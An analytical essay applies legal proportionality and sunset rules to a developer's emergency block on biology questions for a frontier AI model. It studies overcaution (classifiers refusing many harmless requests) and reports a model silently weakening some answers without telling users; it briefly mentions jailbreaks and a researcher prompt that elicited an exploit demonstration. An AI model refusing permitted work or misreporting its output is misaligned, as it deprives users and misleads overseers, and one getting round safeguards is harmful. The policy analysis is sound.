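# Proportionality and sunset rules for emergency blanket restrictions on AI model capabilities

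## Blanket blocks and the law of emergencies

A blanket block is a restriction on an AI system that covers a whole subject or kind of task, including harmless requests. Developers resort to one when a model is capable enough in some field to help someone do serious harm and they can't reliably tell that person's requests from everyone else's. Biology is the usual example, because much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine would also help someone make a weapon. The American company Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions for this reason when it released its language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

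Governments have faced a similar problem for much longer. In a war or an epidemic, a state may restrict many people to stop a few, and courts and treaties have roughly settled when it may do so and when it must stop. Two ideas from this law are most relevant to AI. Proportionality means a restriction may do no more damage than its purpose warrants. A sunset rule ends a restriction on a set date unless someone decides to renew it. But human-rights law binds states far more than companies, so it is debatable how much of it a private developer should adopt.

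### How a block works

Developers enforce these blocks with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that examines requests, and often the main model's answers too, and stops those it judges to fall in a restricted area. The classifier gives each request a score, roughly an estimate of how likely it is to belong to that area. If the score is below the developer's chosen threshold, the main model answers as usual. If it is above, the system either refuses or passes the request to a less capable model, which developers call fallback. Fable 5 uses fallback. At launch, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened, and argued that an answer from its older model Claude Opus 4.8 was a far better experience than a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), besides using classifiers, the company trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests and searches past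 usage for patterns of misuse.

Picture the scores as a line from 0 to 100. Near 0 sits a pupil's question about why leaves are green. Somewhere in the middle sits a question about how a certain virus enters a cell, which a medical student or a weapon-maker might ask. Near 100 sits an open request for help in making a pathogen deadlier. The threshold is a mark on this line, and the system stops everything to the right of it. The scores are imperfect, so an honest virologist may land at 85 and a careful criminal, who has dressed up a request as coursework, at 35. Suppose that 10,000 biology requests come in and 10 of them are harmful. With invented but plausible numbers, three settings of the threshold might work out like this:

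| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| 50 | 9 | 1 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 6,000 |

Harmless requests that the classifier stops are false positives. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 catches three more harmful requests but adds 480 false positives, or 160 for each. Lowering it again to 20 catches one more harmful request and adds 5,500 false positives. Whether that last step is justified depends on what the requester could have done with the answer. It seems justified if the answer might have started a pandemic, but not if any university library holds the same information. Harmful requests are also so rare that even at a threshold of 80, 20 of the 26 people stopped have done nothing wrong.

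Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. A blanket block is, in effect, a safety margin wide enough to cover most of a subject. The margin allows for classifier mistakes and for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around the safeguards. A minor jailbreak, as Anthropic describes it, only unlocks requests within the margin, so the responses it produces are very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

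Moving a classifier's threshold reduces either false positives or missed attacks, but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce both, because it gives the virologist a lower score and the disguised criminal a higher one. Anthropic took this approach with biology in August 2026, when it rewrote the rules the classifier learns from and retrained it. This matters when judging a block, because a developer's claim that fewer false positives must mean more missed attacks applies only to its current classifier.

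### Three origins

Some blocks are precautions taken at launch. Tests show that a new model could help with something dangerous, but the tools for sorting requests are not ready, so the developer has to either delay the release or block a whole subject. For Fable 5, the delay would have been "weeks or months", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic said at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the older model "for the time being", and conceded that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. No attack had prompted the block, and the company gave no end date.

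Other blocks respond to an incident. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Yet every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. So by its own account, Anthropic widened the block after an incident that exposed no capability unique to Fable 5. It was trying to get a government order lifted at the time, and that pressure probably had as much to do with the new classifier as the risk did.

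The example of a block by government is the US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the department sent a letter telling the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. The shutdown went further than a blanket block on a subject, since it removed the models for every purpose, but it came about in the same way. The order was aimed at one group, but because nobody could tell who belonged to it, the restriction applied to every user of a product that the company described as "deployed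 to hundreds of millions of people", in a statement carried by AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

### What the law counts as an emergency

A legal emergency is more serious than an urgent problem. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 both allow a state to derogate from, or formally and temporarily suspend, some of its human-rights duties. Both require a public emergency that threatens "the life of the nation" (the European text also names war), and both permit only measures "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". The Covenant also requires the state to proclaim the emergency officially and forbids measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Under both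 treaties, states may never suspend certain rights, including freedom from torture. The state must tell the treaty's secretary-general what measures it has taken and why, and report when they end. Neither article limits how long a derogation may last.

Most restrictions do not require a state to derogate from a right. Rights such as free expression and free movement have their own limitation clauses, and a state can restrict these rights within those clauses if it shows that the restriction is proportionate. If a state imposed a typical AI block, a court would probably treat it as this kind of limitation.

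The order of June 2026 comes closest to an emergency measure in how it was issued, but its legal form was different. The government acted overnight, citing national security, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the company's complaint that the letter did not specify the concern. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security thought the most likely source was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent statute that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence, without anyone declaring an emergency. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more doubtful, because the letter targeted the models themselves and did not identify particular controlled outputs. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over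 AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented. The order came without the public proclamation and stated reasons that a derogation would have required.

A response to an incident at least has a triggering event, which may pass. The Amazon report was nowhere near a threat to the life of a nation, but a jailbreak that attackers were already using to wreck power grids or banking systems, Anthropic's example of the most severe class, might be such a threat.

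Precautionary blocks at launch fit the emergency model worst. Nothing has happened yet, and the danger will not subside, because the model will be just as capable next year. But the developer's inability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones can be temporary, which makes quarantine a closer analogy than war. Unlike isolation, which confines people known to be ill, quarantine confines people who may have caught a disease. Most have not, but no one can yet tell which, so quarantine naturally lasts as long as it takes to find out. A launch block is likewise justified by the developer's inability to sort requests, and that justification weakens as the classifier improves, even if the danger does not change.

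### The proportionality test

Courts in many countries judge restrictions by some version of a test that the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *R v Oakes* in 1986. Police had found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil. A statute presumed that anyone who possessed a narcotic intended to traffic in it, unless the accused proved otherwise. The court struck down the presumption because it was not rational to infer an intent to sell from possession of so small a quantity. Like a block on a subject, the statute treated everyone who showed a weak sign of danger as dangerous.

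The leading British statement comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury had forbidden the whole British financial sector to deal with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, on account of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. Lord Reed drew four questions from *Oakes*, which UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) sets out in full. In slightly plainer words:

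1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the objective?
3. Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Do the effects on the people restricted outweigh the importance of the objective, to the extent that the measure will contribute to it?

A blanket block will nearly always satisfy the rational connection requirement. Canadian courts call this requirement "not particularly onerous", and Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* notes that it is enough if some applications of a law serve its purpose. A block on biology meets that standard because it stops some dangerous requests, even if it also stops harmless ones.

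The argument is mostly about milder measures and balance. Lord Reed repeated the American judge Harry Blackmun's warning that a judge would have to be "unimaginative indeed" not to think of a slightly less drastic measure in almost any case. He guarded against this by asking whether a milder measure could be used without "unacceptably compromising" the objective. Lord Sumption's lead judgment, in the passage that UK Human Rights Blog (2013) quotes, omitted that qualifier and asked only whether a less intrusive measure could have been used. The Canadian position is close to Lord Reed's. A government need not accept a less effective alternative, but it should bring evidence of why it did not choose a milder one. Whoever imposes the limit bears the burden of proof. Where scientific evidence is inconclusive or impossible to obtain, reason and logic may be enough, which is useful when a danger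 has not yet materialised.

Under the closing words of the fourth question, only the part of the danger that the block removes counts in its favor. A developer who weighs the full harm of a pandemic against the inconvenience to some biologists is making the wrong comparison. For the threshold of 20 in the table above, compared with a threshold of 50, the right comparison is between one harmful request in 10,000 and 5,500 false positives.

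A measure that burdens mostly innocent people can still pass a proportionality test. LawNow, a Canadian legal magazine, illustrates the *Oakes* test with random roadside police stops. The stops amount to arbitrary detention, but the Supreme Court of Canada has upheld them because they help catch and deter drunk drivers and burden sober drivers very little.

Bank Mellat won by five votes to four. The majority held that singling it out was arbitrary, because the risk the Treasury feared was inherent in banking and no greater at this bank than at comparable ones. Lord Sumption relied on a 2004 case in which the House of Lords quashed Britain's derogation for the detention without trial of foreign terrorist suspects, in part because British suspects who posed the same threat remained free. The order of June 2026 looks vulnerable to both lines of reasoning. It singled out foreigners, and it singled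 out one company's models over a behaviour that, on Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could match. However, British precedents do not bind the US Commerce Department, and the department may have had information it did not share. The four dissenters in *Bank Mellat* allowed the Treasury a wide margin of judgement in such matters and thought it had good reasons for leaving other Iranian banks alone. A developer who adopts the test should expect it to organise disputes but not settle them, since the nine judges agreed on the questions and still split almost evenly on the answers.

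The court also held, by six to three, that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond before acting.

European Union law has a shorter proportionality test, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) uses it to examine how much testing of general-purpose models a regulator may justifiably demand under the EU's AI Act. American law has no single test. A rule that restricts speech for its content must survive strict scrutiny. Among other things, it must use the least restrictive means, which is the mildest measure that would achieve the aim about as well. A content-neutral rule need not be the mildest available, but it must leave other ways to communicate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds the distinction unclear for AI safety rules and advises regulators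 to prepare for either standard.

### Sunset clauses and review clauses

The direction against Bank Mellat would have lapsed after 28 days if Parliament had not approved it. This is a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless someone decides to renew it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the measure at set times, but the measure stays in force if nobody acts. Anthropic's statement at launch that it hoped to narrow its safeguards "as soon as possible" was neither kind of clause, because it set no date for ending or reviewing them.

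A sunset clause may not end an emergency measure if the measure can be renewed repeatedly. On 17 August 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency because the statute behind US export controls was expiring. Such an emergency ends each year unless the president continues it. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) records one renewal, and the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) received a notice with the same title the following August, 25 years after the declaration.

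### The objection that a company is not a state

All this law governs what states may do to people who have rights. The Canadian test, as Department of Justice Canada points out, applies only after a court finds that a right has been limited. Nobody has a right to Fable 5, and a customer who dislikes the block can switch to a rival. Anthropic could also have chosen not to release the model, and it seems odd that a company free to withhold a whole product should have to justify withholding part of it.

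This is correct as a statement of the law, since a court would not put Lord Reed's questions to a developer's decision about its own product. It is less convincing as a reason for developers to ignore the questions, and the point about rivals is the weakest part. Anthropic defended the biology block on the ground that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is so, an honest researcher cannot find them anywhere else either. If rivals do offer the same capabilities, the researcher can switch, but so can the weapon-maker, and the block achieves much less. Going elsewhere is still a real remedy for someone who wants a blood test explained, because an older model will do nearly as well, but it often is not for research at the frontier. In the figures published with Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the successor to Fable 5 scored 52.6% on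 a test of scientific research tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%. Rivals may also come to restrict the same things, because Anthropic is drafting a common standard for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which has obvious merits and would tend to make their blocks more alike.

The argument from the whole to the part leaves out who bears the loss. A company that withholds a model entirely loses the revenue from it, so it has a strong reason to keep the delay short. If it blocks only one subject, it can still sell the model to everyone else. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, so most customers would hardly have noticed them, and the pressure to narrow the block had to come from a minority.

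Emergency law also guards against failures of judgement that are not unique to governments. Officials are criticised for years if they let an attack through, but mostly not if they restrict too many people for too long. They also hold the evidence, and find it easier to leave a measure in place than to end it. A safety team at an AI company works under much the same incentives. Anthropic itself invoked public-law standards when it was subject to a government order. It said in June 2026 that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order had not met those standards. Its users could reasonably hold the company's own blocks to the same standards.

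No one needs a court's permission to adopt the standards. Developers already bind themselves with published policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection, and a similar policy on blocks could state an aim, a scope, an end date and a reviewer. When a government orders the block, constitutional law applies directly rather than by analogy, although *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* notes that the US Supreme Court has permitted restrictions on speech in the interest of national security.

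The analogy is weak in places. A company has no treaty duties to suspend and no treaty body to notify, so only derogation's practice of announcing a restriction and giving reasons carries over. The burden is also lighter, because fallback gives people a somewhat worse answer, while quarantine confines them. Lord Sumption faced a similar difficulty in comparing a bank's business with a prisoner's liberty. He accepted that the two are "not in the same category of human values" but held that the principle was not fundamentally different. UK Human Rights Blog reports that Lord Reed was less convinced, and adds that how strictly a court applies the test depends on the right at stake. A developer's block should therefore face the same questions but a less demanding standard, since the standard for derogation, "strictly required", is too severe for most blocks.

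The hardest gap to close is the lack of outside review. The Treasury had to persuade Parliament within 28 days and then defend its order before judges, who quashed it. A developer that blocks a subject on its own initiative writes the rule, runs the classifier, holds the evidence about the danger and hears the complaints. It can also rewrite a voluntary policy as soon as the policy becomes inconvenient.

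## The biology block on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and set it to pass most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The company narrowed the block on 7 August, but in September ordinary users still could not use Fable 5.1 for professional biology research. Anthropic explained its reasons at some length and published a few figures, so an outsider can follow most of what it did, but it is much harder to find out how long the company intended to keep the block.

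### Why Anthropic widened its biology safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It said then that it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and by June it thought they were.

Anthropic's previous models already had a narrow biology classifier, which stopped a small selection of requests related to bioweapons. Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer relying on it: the company had "reason for concern" that well-resourced malicious actors were trying to get help from its models with very risky biological research, and the models had become better at real scientific work. It gave no details about the malicious actors. It described a test on viruses as evidence of the models' scientific ability.

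The test used adeno-associated viruses, which don't cause disease and which gene therapists use to carry DNA into patients' cells. The DNA travels inside a protein shell. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied 1,000 unpublished sequences for altered shells, and the model had to estimate how likely each one was to assemble into a working shell. This skill is useful for designing therapies, but Anthropic feared it would also help people design dangerous viruses. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised protein models at the task without specific training.

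Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, gives fuller results that make the test a weaker argument for this block. Every model Anthropic tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward beat the specialised protein model, including Opus 4.8, to which Fable 5 was passing its biology requests. Mythos 5 did score highest, and its lead was widest when the testers also supplied data from a different type of the virus, which could mislead as easily as help. The other models did worse with these data while Mythos 5 held steady, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement.

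In the same document, Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model, as it had several earlier models, and kept the existing classifiers for that danger. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models, and it imposed the broad block because of that doubt.

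The result that worried Anthropic most came from an exercise in crop defence. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with a specialist in language models. Each pair used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered strain of rice blast, a fungal disease. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had produced better plans than all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. The exercise suggests that Mythos 5 can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but it can't show by how much, because there were only six teams and none worked without the model.

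Results were more mixed in a trial closer to the feared harm, in which five teams of three used the model to construct scenarios for a biological catastrophe. The non-experts reported moderate to high help with most steps, but reviewers who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. Mythos 5 was also poor at coming up with new ideas, and it often carried out a flawed request even after spotting the flaw. Anthropic said it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

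A narrow list of forbidden questions does little to stop a team of experts, because their requests look like ordinary research. Anthropic gave two examples in August. Researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists behind captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The company also cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

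A classifier is a limited defence against the most capable of these states. In the system card, Anthropic estimated that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritising this. The block therefore works mainly against teams that have money and training but cannot break into an AI company.

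### What the block stopped

Anthropic has described the scope of the block in three different ways. In the launch announcement, it said Fable 5's fallback would apply to "most requests related to biology and chemistry". In the system card, it described classifiers that "restrict access to frontier research capabilities in biology", which sounds far narrower. By August, it was saying it had deliberately launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". Someone who had read only the system card would not have expected the block to cover a question about a blood test.

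The August wording best fits what Anthropic then released from the block. The company listed interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology as a student, and said doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical tasks, none of which is frontier research.

A day after the launch, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that Fable 5 was refusing customers' harmless questions. The blocked greeting looks like a malfunction, since nobody would block the word "hello" as a precaution, and it may have had nothing to do with biology. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) described the over-blocking as a running joke and reported that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. Even after the August update, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". These anecdotes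 show that the block caught trivial requests, but not how often.

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions doesn't show how often the block affected biologists. It covers all of Fable 5's fallback classifiers, including those for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, so the share due to biology must have been smaller. It is also an average over all users, and most people who use Fable 5 to write software never ask about biology. For a biologist the rate would have been far higher, and based on the company's own description of the block, it was probably close to every session. Anthropic published no figure for people who regularly ask about biology.

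What happened to a stopped request depended on how the user reached the model. On Anthropic's website and in its apps, the request automatically fell back to Opus, with a notice. Businesses that build their own products on Fable 5 connect to it through a programming interface, and Anthropic explained in the system card that the default there was a refusal with a coded reason. A hospital's own software, for example, would get no answer from Opus unless its developer had built fallback or switched it on.

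Either way, the user learned of the block. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Fable 5's limits on help with AI development, which at launch weakened the model's answers without notice to the user.

### How Anthropic narrowed the block in August

The block affected nobody for nearly three weeks in June because the US export-control order had taken the whole model offline. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported its return on 1 July. The August update came five weeks later.

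Anthropic trains these classifiers from a written document, called a constitution, that sets out which content to block and which to allow. To narrow the block, it rewrote this document over several weeks to exempt harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then retrained the classifier on new data that followed the revised rules, and checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on dual-use research.

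Since launch, Anthropic had required every customer of its Mythos-class models, including businesses, to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. It justified this mostly as a defence against attacks, but said the data would also help it find and reduce false positives.

In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. If that figure is accurate and the mix of requests stayed the same, about 85 of every 100 biology requests that the launch classifier stopped were ones Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later.

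But the company has since described the figure differently. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Anthropic wrote that the new safeguards fired 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". Suppose the launch classifier had stopped 1,000 biology requests, 700 of them harmless elementary questions and 300 about research. An 85% cut in all fallbacks would leave 150, but an 85% cut in the elementary ones alone would leave 405 (105 elementary and 300 research), a total cut of only about 60%. The two statements agree only if nearly everything the launch classifier stopped was elementary. That is possible, and it would mean that the original block mostly affected people with no connection to research.

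Anthropic did not say how many harmful requests either version of the classifier missed, so it is hard to tell where the improvement came from. Anthropic attributed it partly to the classifier's improved ability to tell harmless questions from dual-use ones. But in the same announcement it also moved the boundary, so that many requests once inside the safety margin now fell outside it. Some of the 85% may therefore come from accepting a thinner margin, which is a legitimate decision but one that a developer could in principle make on the first day.

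Anthropic also did not mention chemistry in the announcement, although the launch block had covered it as well as biology. The company gave no figure for how often ordinary chemistry questions still went to the weaker model.

### What stayed blocked

After the update, Fable 5 still fell back when asked about virology, toxicology and molecular design (planning new proteins and drugs). Anthropic acknowledged that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It also kept a safety margin around these subjects, so some very low-risk questions would still trigger the classifier.

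By August the reason for the block had changed. In June Anthropic was blocking questions about symptoms because it had not yet built a classifier that could separate them out. In August it blocked virology deliberately, because the same answer could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and the text of a request often doesn't reveal which. Sorting subjects more accurately would not solve that problem. Anthropic instead proposed giving access to vetted researchers, and by 1 September it had enrolled the first participants in a programme to do this.

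By August, blocked requests went to a better fallback model, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* described as coming "close to the frontier intelligence" of Fable 5 at half the price. According to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*, its biology safeguards resembled those of Opus 4.8, which made it the company's most capable generally available model for scientific research. A biologist without vetted access was therefore at least as well off with the cheaper model. On the test of scientific research tasks that Anthropic published in September, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7% with its safeguards on and its biology tasks going to Opus 5. The difference is about equal to the test's margin of error.

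Fable 5.1 reopened the gap at 52.6%, even though its biology tasks also went to Opus 5. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, designed proteins for 12 targets and that nearly half of them bound, compared with 10–15% typically in the field. Ordinary users of Fable 5.1 could not use this ability because molecular design remained blocked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company kept the same biological safeguards because it again judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but fell short of CB-2. In the same release, Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity restrictions to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, and expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. The company was evidently ready to defend a line between finding a flaw and exploiting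 it, but it drew no comparable line within professional biology.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five months after it introduced the block "for the time being". *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that Fable still had "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" and invited organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos instead.

### The comparison with a delayed release

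Anthropic defends the broad launch block mainly by saying that it avoided a delay of "weeks or months". In June the company had already said its priority was to release the model safely and as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

This argument is strong on its own terms. Programmers and lawyers got Fable 5 in June instead of, perhaps, August. Biologists who used Anthropic's apps got answers from Opus 4.8, which they would have had during a delay anyway. So compared with a delayed release, hardly anyone lost by the block and a great many people gained. The estimate of the delay also looks honest, since the update came 59 days after launch, within the estimated range.

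The argument assumes there were only two choices, but Anthropic could also have launched with a somewhat narrower block that allowed school biology and questions about symptoms from the start. By its own account, it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier in "several weeks", and it had been preparing safeguards for a general release since at least April. Outsiders cannot judge whether it could have done this work before June. A classifier has to withstand deliberate attempts to get around it, which Anthropic pointed out takes further research and testing. The team may have been fully occupied with cybersecurity. The launch announcement reports more than 1,000 hours of outside attempts to defeat the cybersecurity safeguards, but no such result for biology.

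Comparing the block with a delayed release is most useful for the first two months, when the block stood in for work that Anthropic was in fact doing. The comparison is less useful for virology or drug design in November. Delay was hardly a realistic alternative there, because Fable 5 might never have come out if Anthropic had held it back until it could safely open these subjects to everyone. For this part of the block, it is more useful to compare other ways of restricting the same work, such as a narrower list of techniques or quicker access for laboratories whose identity Anthropic could check.

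### What Anthropic promised at launch

Anthropic hoped to narrow the safeguards but gave no date for doing so. The only timing it gave in the launch announcement was for vetted access, which it expected to open to some biomedical researchers and companies "in the coming weeks". It did not name a condition for lifting the block, such as a required accuracy for a new classifier, or say who would decide.

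The system card doesn't fill these gaps. In its description of the new safeguards, Anthropic says only that it would work on their precision after launch, having put coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly". The card's summary of chemical and biological risks also gives no end date or condition for lifting the block. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, but the company gave neither this officer nor anyone else the task of deciding whether the block was still needed.

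Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic imposed the block although Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the threshold in the company's own policy. If the model had reached it, critics could have used the policy's published definition to argue that Anthropic had overstated the danger. Because Anthropic acted out of caution below the threshold, no one could use that definition to decide when the block should end. Anthropic must have applied some standard in August, when it decided that the retrained classifier was good enough to use, but it did not publish one before or after.

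Anthropic came closest to promising a review of the block with its plan to discuss, in a forthcoming Risk Report, how much its safeguards had reduced the danger and how much remained. The report could show that the block was too weak, but Anthropic did not commit to considering there whether it was too broad.

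## Showing that a block is necessary

Anthropic explained its biology block in several documents over two months and described the block's scope differently in each. A developer can avoid this by writing a finding of necessity before a block starts. This is a short, dated document that sets out why the developer needs the block, so that a reviewer can later check whether the reasons were good and whether they still hold. It should answer five questions:

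1. What harm should the block prevent, and who might cause it?
2. What evidence is there that the danger is real?
3. How would an answer from the model lead to the harm?
4. How much protection would the block add to existing defences?
5. Which milder measures did the developer reject, and why?

Emergency law asks states for much the same things, but courts and treaty bodies differ on how strong the evidence must be.

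### How much proof the law requires

The least demanding standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's smallpox case, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). In 1902 the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, briefly stated that smallpox was present in the city and still spreading, and ordered residents without a recent vaccination to get one. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him five dollars. The Supreme Court majority upheld the fine, holding that judges should strike down a health measure only if it has "no real or substantial relation" to its purpose or plainly invades a constitutional right. Jacobson had wanted to show that vaccination was useless and dangerous, but the majority answered that a legislature may choose between competing medical opinions. Under this test, scientific doubt favours the authority. A block on all of biology would pass easily, since some biology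 does help people make weapons, and so would a far wider block. The test excludes pointless measures, but a measure can pass it without being necessary.

*Lawless v Ireland (No 3)* (1961) sets a higher standard. Ireland had interned Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army, from July to December 1957 without bringing him before a judge. The European Court of Human Rights held that this was incompatible with the ordinary right to liberty, but Ireland had derogated from that right. The judges defined a public emergency as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency which affects the whole population" and threatens the organised life of the community. They found that Ireland had "reasonably deduced" such an emergency from several facts, including a secret army on its territory and an alarming rise in attacks. They separately accepted that Ireland needed to detain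 people without trial, because the ordinary courts had failed to contain the violence and frightened witnesses made it hard to gather evidence. A government can meet this standard without being certain, but it must point to facts that a court can examine.

Two United Nations documents on Article 4 of the Covenant are stricter: the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which legal experts had drafted in Sicily the year before, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). Under the Siracusa Principles, the state bears the burden of justification, so doubt counts against it, and its own judgement is not conclusive. A derogation must respond to an actual or imminent danger, and a state may not impose one "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". The committee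 adds that a state must justify each specific measure as well as the emergency itself. It considers ordinary limits on movement or assembly generally sufficient even in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident.

Almost no launch block could meet the Siracusa standard for derogations, because a launch block guards against a danger that is still only potential. The Siracusa Principles also set a less strict standard for ordinary limitations, which is a better comparison for a block on a product. A limitation must respond to "a pressing public or social need", and one imposed to protect health must address a serious threat and aim specifically at preventing disease or injury. The danger need not be imminent, but the state still bears the burden of proof and may restrict people no more than its purpose requires.

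A sensible standard for developers would combine these rules on limitations with the reasoning in *Lawless*. The developer would have to list facts from which an informed outsider could reasonably infer the danger, but it would not have to prove that an attack was coming. If its tests left the danger uncertain, the developer would state in its finding what was unknown and which test could settle it. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it was much less sure than before whether its model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but it did not say what result would resolve the doubt.

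### What to write down

"Biological misuse" is too vague a description of a threat. The Siracusa Principles forbid states from using national security as a pretext for "vague or arbitrary limitations". A developer that hasn't decided whom it wants to stop will also struggle to decide what to block, because a novice may need someone to explain a routine laboratory method, while a trained team may need help with a research problem that few people have solved. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts. About 70% believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of a bioweapon, or will within two to three years, and their main worry was help for less skilled people and states. The survey records opinions, and it would be weak support for Anthropic's June block, which mainly targeted well-funded teams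 of experts.

Evidence can also come from misuse that the developer has caught. In September Anthropic disclosed five cases since the previous December of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases to show that researchers associated with "state actors of concern" routinely evade its access controls. Bettelheim and Owens quote the company's caution that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". A finding that a block is necessary should likewise state what its evidence does not show. Some of the cases may have predated Fable 5, and if so Anthropic could have described them in June, at least to a trusted reviewer.

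To answer the third question, a developer should list the steps between a model's answer and the harm, and note which steps the model makes easier. *Jacobson* requires only some real connection, but the developer can also use the list to judge how much a block would achieve. If the hardest step is laboratory work that the model cannot do, blocking its explanations achieves less. Some subjects, such as the meaning of a blood test, are not part of any path to a weapon. Blocking them can be justified only if the classifier cannot separate them from subjects that are, and the evidence for that is the classifier's error rate. Following the Human Rights Committee's rule that each measure needs its own justification, a developer that blocks biology and chemistry together should write a finding for each.

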